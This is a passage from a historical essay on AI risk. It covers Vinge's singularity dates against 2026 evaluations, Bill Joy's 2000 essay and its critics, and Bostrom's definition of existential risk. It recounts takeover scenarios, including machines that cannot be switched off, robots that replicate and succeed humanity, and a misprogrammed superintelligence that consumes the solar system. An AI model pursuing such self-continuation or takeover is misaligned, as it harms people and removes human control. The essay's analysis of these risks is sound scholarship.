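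The brain's computing power was a more practical worry. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more than generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every 18 months, closing the smaller gap would take about 15 years. Closing the larger one would take about 50, until well past 2030.

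In that case, Vinge expected hardware improvements to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. Computers would be very powerful, but none would ever wake up. Processor speeds did stall in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers kept adding computing power by running many processors in parallel.

In his later talks, Vinge moved the likely point of failure from hardware to software. In September 2005 he proposed a gloomy law that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Every tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to software's effectiveness, so exponential growth in computing would produce only linear gains. In 2007 he called the resulting period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly enthusiasts in 2040 asking where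 the Singularity was. Symptoms of this period would include spectacular failures of large software projects, falling demand for better chips, and software that only software engineers could still create.

Vinge sketched three futures that might follow: a return to nuclear confrontation, a long and peaceful golden age, and repeated cycles of disaster and recovery. He found the cycles much more plausible than the golden age and recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance. He had not given up his forecast, however. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, he called the Singularity the most likely outcome, but in his own notes he called it the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome, which leaves open the possibility that a catastrophe is more likely.

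### His dates in December 2026

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave no probability, so the forecast is hard to score, but none arrived before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. His abstract predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. No such intelligence existed when that period ended in 2023, but "technological means" is vague enough that people can dispute whether the prediction came true.

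Recent measurements make the 2030 date look less fanciful. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These results also count against the Age of Failed Dreams, a scenario in which software stops improving.

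The growth rate is more certain than the number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

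If the doubling continued to the end of 2030, the horizon would exceed a century of full-time work. Vinge would have distrusted the calculation. He advised in his April 2005 talk, "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated," although he based his own dates largely on the trend in computer hardware.

Being able to complete long, checkable tasks also doesn't make a model superior to humans in general. METR tested judgment as well, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

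The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap by giving models its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, the leading models averaged 65% on Epoch's marking scheme (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 82%. Yet none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research, they reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

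Vinge set a higher standard than the ability to do an employee's work. In 2007 he defined the Singularity by creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". The management scholar Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Fable 5.2 only "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. The leading systems therefore do not meet even the definition of weak superhumanity, which assumes a mind fully equal to a human one that is then sped up. They work faster than people and outperform most people at some tasks, but are worse at others.

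There is little sign yet of the runaway, either. METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. According to Newsroom America, a separate METR study suggests that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Outsiders cannot properly check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If a doubled pace lasted, the four years left before Vinge's deadline would bring as much progress as eight years at the old rate.

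Vinge saw many reasons to be hopeful about a "soft takeoff", a transition lasting years, but he dreaded a "hard takeoff", which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. In 1993 he had imagined the researchers' astonishment when it happened: "But all our previous models were catatonic!" That description would not fit the models of 2026, which evaluators test every few months and find more capable each time.

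## Bill Joy's 2000 essay, the replies and the naming of existential risk

Vinge had argued that competition would make people continue despite any warning. Bill Joy, who had spent 25 years helping to build computers, thought people could still choose to stop some of the work.

Joy studied at the University of Michigan and at Berkeley before co-founding Sun Microsystems in 1982, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Bill Joy* (2011). Sun made workstations and developed the programming language Java, and by 2000 Joy was its chief scientist. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) warned that new technologies might drive humans to extinction. The reporter Markoff (2000) called him "an unlikely prophet" because his industry was usually self-satisfied.

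### What alarmed him

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998. He was sitting in a hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle during a technology conference when the inventor Ray Kurzweil came over. Kurzweil said that technology would improve faster and faster and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle answered that this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record, which included inventing the first reading machine for the blind. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which people gain near immortality by merging with robotic technology. Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers.

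A passage that Kurzweil quoted in the book troubled Joy most. Its author supposed that machines could do everything better than people, and considered two cases. In the first, the machines make their own decisions. People let them decide more and more because the results are better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make intelligently. People do not hand over power on purpose, and the machines do not seize it, but by then turning them off "would amount to suicide". In the second case, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. A ruthless elite may exterminate everyone else. A kinder one may lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity dies out, or keep people fed, occupied and psychologically adjusted, like domestic animals.

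Readers discover only on the next page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and wounded many others. One of them gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. But he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage and felt he had to confront it, since calling Kaczynski a Luddite did not answer his argument. That was reasonable, because the soundness of an argument does not depend on who makes it. But according to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), sensationalists seized on the quotation, although Joy's subject was the risks of future technology.

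The first case closely resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025. Depending on machines does not by itself make people their servants, which is also true of the machines Butler described. Kaczynski's conclusion therefore also requires that nobody will understand the decisions well enough to tell a failing machine from a good one.

Joy found similar ideas in *Robot*, a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared humans with the marsupials of South America. Moravec wrote that placental mammals came south when a land bridge joined the continent to North America, and eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. In the same way, he argued, robot industries competing for matter, energy and space would drive up prices until people could not afford to live. He thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing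 the robots' output to support people, but he still expected robots to succeed humanity in the end. Joy also quoted the historian George Dyson, who suspected that nature was "on the side of the machines" and whose book *Darwin Among the Machines* takes its title from Butler's letter.

Moravec oversimplified the natural history, since opossums survived in South America and spread north. His economic argument also has a gap. People, unlike the marsupials, can own their competitors. If they own the robot firms, the profits belong to them, and rising prices squeeze out only those who own nothing. Moravec's conclusion requires robots that own themselves, or human owners who let everyone else go without.

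### Three technologies that can copy themselves

Joy's argument covered genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics. He treated artificial intelligence mainly as the mind of a robot, so it was one danger among three. He argued that the three technologies shared self-replication, the ability of an organism or device to make copies of itself that can also make copies.

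Someone who wanted a billion bombs would have to build every one of them, but a device that copies itself has to be built only once. If every copy also copies itself, the number doubles at each step, reaching 1,024 after ten doublings, about a million after twenty and about a billion after thirty. At one doubling an hour, reaching a billion takes 30 hours.

Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to need large programmes. Joy thought the new technologies would let an individual or a small group cause mass destruction without large facilities or rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote. Companies were doing most of the work to develop these technologies, and he saw no profit for them in publicizing the dangers.

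Joy feared that someone would release a genetically engineered plague, either by accident or deliberately, as a bereaved biologist does in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*. His fear about nanotechnology was "gray goo", which the engineer Eric Drexler had described in *Engines of Creation*: tiny machines that would reproduce like bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. His fear about robotics was that intelligent robots would make evolved copies of themselves and become a species that replaced ours. He also thought that people who moved their minds into machines, as Kurzweil hoped to do, might well lose their humanity.

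Joy based his dates on expected progress in hardware. Until 1999 he had thought chips would reach their physical limits in about 2010. Then the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made of individual molecules were now practical, and Joy concluded that progress could continue for another 30 years. He expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which is what twenty doublings at 18-month intervals would produce. He thought this would make an intelligent robot possible, and that a robot species would then be "only a small step" away. He also thought it quite likely that Drexler's assemblers, molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, would arrive within 20 years.

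The assembler forecast was wrong, as nobody had built one by 2020 and nobody has since. The forecast date for intelligent robots is still four years away. The step from an intelligent robot to a robot species looks much larger than Joy supposed, because machines still rely on people to make and repair them, as they did in Butler's day.

### Odds, shields and escape

Joy cited two estimates of the odds of extinction. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk at 30% or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", adding that people had always accused him of optimism. Both figures are personal judgments, because nobody can count how often species like ours survive such technologies. Joy gave no time period for either, although a 30% risk over a century is very different from the same risk over ten thousand years.

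Joy considered two ways of avoiding the danger without giving anything up. One was to settle other worlds. If Kurzweil and Moravec were right, people might have to leave by the middle of the century, and he asked who would take responsibility for the majority left behind. He also thought the settlers would probably take their problems with them.

The other was to build shields, such as the defensive nanotechnology Drexler had proposed to act as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. He also claimed that developing shields against any of the three technologies would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. That is plausible for swarms of tiny machines, but hardly for a vaccine, an air filter or a test that detects a new virus early.

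### What relinquishment would require

Joy concluded that the only realistic alternative was relinquishment, which meant restricting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He did not list what to give up. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention that followed. As Joy told it, the Americans realized that such weapons would take enormous effort to create, but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them.

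Countries would have to check on one another. Joy wrote that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work. Outsiders can detect the radioactivity from nuclear tests, but a genetics laboratory may look much the same whether its staff are working on a medicine or a weapon. Inspectors would need to examine companies' laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy, and suggested new protections for intellectual property so that firms would accept inspection.

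Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on violations, even if they suffered badly for it. He had the atomic bomb in mind. The physicists at Los Alamos had started work because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, yet they carried on after Germany surrendered, and Joy thought the most likely reason was momentum.

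In a later article for *The Washington Post*, which the physicist Freeman Dyson quoted in *The New York Review of Books* in 2003, Joy also proposed an international body to examine new dangers in public and stricter liability, with companies insuring themselves against the consequences of their work. Insurance cannot compensate anyone for a disaster that leaves no survivors, and Joy himself had cited an argument, in a note to the *Wired* essay, that no developer could bear the cost of destroying the biosphere.

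### Whether society has brakes

Joy had written that people were heading into the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) that society could restrain technology. They recalled that forecasters in the 1950s had promised a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours had slowed the industry drastically. Consumers and campaigners were now doing the same to genetically modified food. In a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) added that experts in 1974 still expected about 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but only about 100 were running.

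These restraints work best on a large industry that needs customers, licences and sites. They work less well on a small group making a pathogen, which has no customers to lose. Brown and Duguid thought the links between laboratories would help, because scientists monitor one another's work and can trace a release to its source, but this protects better against a careless colleague than against someone working alone.

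They had a stronger answer on self-replication, which always depends on the surroundings. If nothing limited its growth, a bacterium weighing a trillionth of a gram and dividing every 20 minutes would produce descendants outweighing the Earth in under two days. None has, because bacteria run out of food. Brown and Duguid added that the first self-replicating machines would be fragile and able to survive only in special environments that people controlled. This point still stands and makes gray goo much less likely. It offers less reassurance about disease, which can kill a great many people before it runs short of hosts.

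Their case about robots has held up less well. In 2000 they wrote that robots could not learn "in any significant way" and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's learning, language, common sense or social skills. They later cited a conference where robotics experts rated the possibility of robots eventually displacing humans at zero on a scale of zero to five. AI progress has overturned the claims about learning and language. Leading systems learn from vast amounts of text, converse fluently and complete programming tasks that take skilled people many hours.

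The social part of the argument has lasted better. Brown and Duguid joked that artificial life would pose little threat until it could survive a committee meeting, join a union or pass a law. AI can now contribute to a debate, but it holds no office, and people still decide where to use it. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued similarly that AI is a normal technology and that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, but allowed that a discontinuity, such as AI improving itself, could make this view wrong. An intelligence explosion of the kind Good described might not leave enough time for social constraints to work.

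### Whether a ban would work

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, called the technologies inevitable and asked for ethical guidelines and oversight instead of relinquishment. Max More's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) also dismissed Joy's remedy as unrealistic. Kurzweil later gave his main reason for opposing relinquishment in a print debate, *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. He shared Joy's worry about self-replication, but thought that abandoning a broad field would push it underground, beyond the reach of ethics and regulation, and leave all the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. He added that giving up technological progress would be economic suicide, which is close to Vinge's argument from competition.

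The Soviet Union's record partly supports him. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention but kept developing and stockpiling the weapons until it collapsed in 1991. But an underground project cannot recruit openly or buy equipment freely, and how much this hinders it depends on what the work needs. Joy assumed that knowledge would be enough, but developers of the leading AI models have needed enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, although anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it.

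Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, also opposed relinquishment because he thought people cannot judge a technology's consequences. In *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000), he pointed out that the US military's research agency built the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, to save money on computers, and that nobody foresaw the Web. He wrote that even in hindsight people cannot say whether cars have been good or bad for society. He wanted to wait until there was more than imagination to support the danger.

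But if people cannot foresee consequences, they cannot be confident that a technology is safe either, and waiting works only when the first disaster leaves time to respond. Kurzweil answered that people can see the danger of every college laboratory being able to make new pathogens without foreseeing every use of biotechnology. Dertouzos also argued that the ratio of good to evil uses stays constant because the ratio of good to evil people does. Joy could have accepted that, because he feared that one evil person would be able to do far more harm. Dertouzos also dismissed hardware too readily. He compared expecting faster chips to become smarter with expecting to become brighter by moving one's arms faster, but more computing power has since been one of the main sources of AI progress.

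Freeman Dyson, George Dyson's father, debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001. He agreed that the dangers were real but thought Joy had ignored biologists' record of regulating themselves. After researchers learned to splice genes in the 1970s, two leading biologists called for a moratorium, and laboratories around the world stopped such experiments for ten months while scientists agreed on rules, which banned the most dangerous experiments outright. Dyson reported no serious health hazards in the following 25 years. This history supports Joy's argument as much as Dyson's, because the biologists had practised relinquishment on a small scale.

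Dyson's deeper objection was to censoring research in advance. He quoted John Milton's *Areopagitica* (1644), which asked the English Parliament to let people publish books freely and to punish harmful ones only afterwards. Dyson suggested replacing the word "book" with "experiment". Milton's rule requires that people survive to punish the harm, so it suits most experiments but not one that might kill everybody. Dyson was more persuasive about the Biological Weapons Convention. Although the Soviet Union violated it, he thought the world was far better off with it because it gives countries legal grounds to act when they discover a weapons programme.

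### Present-day proposals to limit AI

Today's nearest counterparts to relinquishment are narrower than Joy's proposal. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. In November 2026, The Next Web reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

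Neither proposal would permanently close a field of knowledge, but both raise Joy's problem of verification. OpenAI suggested using how well a model predicts text as the measure, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected within days that companies could easily game it.

### Bostrom's definition

Nick Bostrom presented an early version of his paper *Existential Risks* in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had started. Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. Such a risk, he wrote, could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

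Taken literally, this definition doesn't cover machines that kill everyone and then flourish, because the machines would themselves be intelligent life that originated on Earth. Bostrom nevertheless counted a superintelligence that annihilates humankind as an existential disaster.

Nick Bostrom divided existential risks into "bangs" (sudden extinction), "crunches" (humanity survives but never reaches a more advanced form), "shrieks" (it reaches only a narrow and mostly undesirable version of that form) and "whimpers" (an advanced civilization slowly loses what people value). He ranked the bangs roughly and tentatively by probability, placing badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we may be living in. An engineered disease and accidental gray goo came next. In his example of badly programmed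 superintelligence, people ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. He also listed flawed superintelligence among the shrieks, but thought a conventional war with robots of roughly human ability extremely unlikely.

Bostrom doubted that bans could stop a technology with large commercial potential, and he thought even one breach could be fatal if the technology produced self-replicating weapons. He preferred to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that defences arrive first. This amounts to building the shields that Joy had rejected. Bostrom also wanted superintelligence early, because it could help reduce other risks. He counted a permanent halt to technological progress as an existential disaster, so relinquishment could become one if it were broad enough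 and never ended.

Bostrom cited Vinge and Joy but not Butler or Good. He listed Vinge's 1993 essay among his sources on superintelligence, alongside books by Moravec and Kurzweil. He credited the controversy over Joy's essay with drawing attention to some of these risks, and thanked Joy for discussions that had helped the paper.
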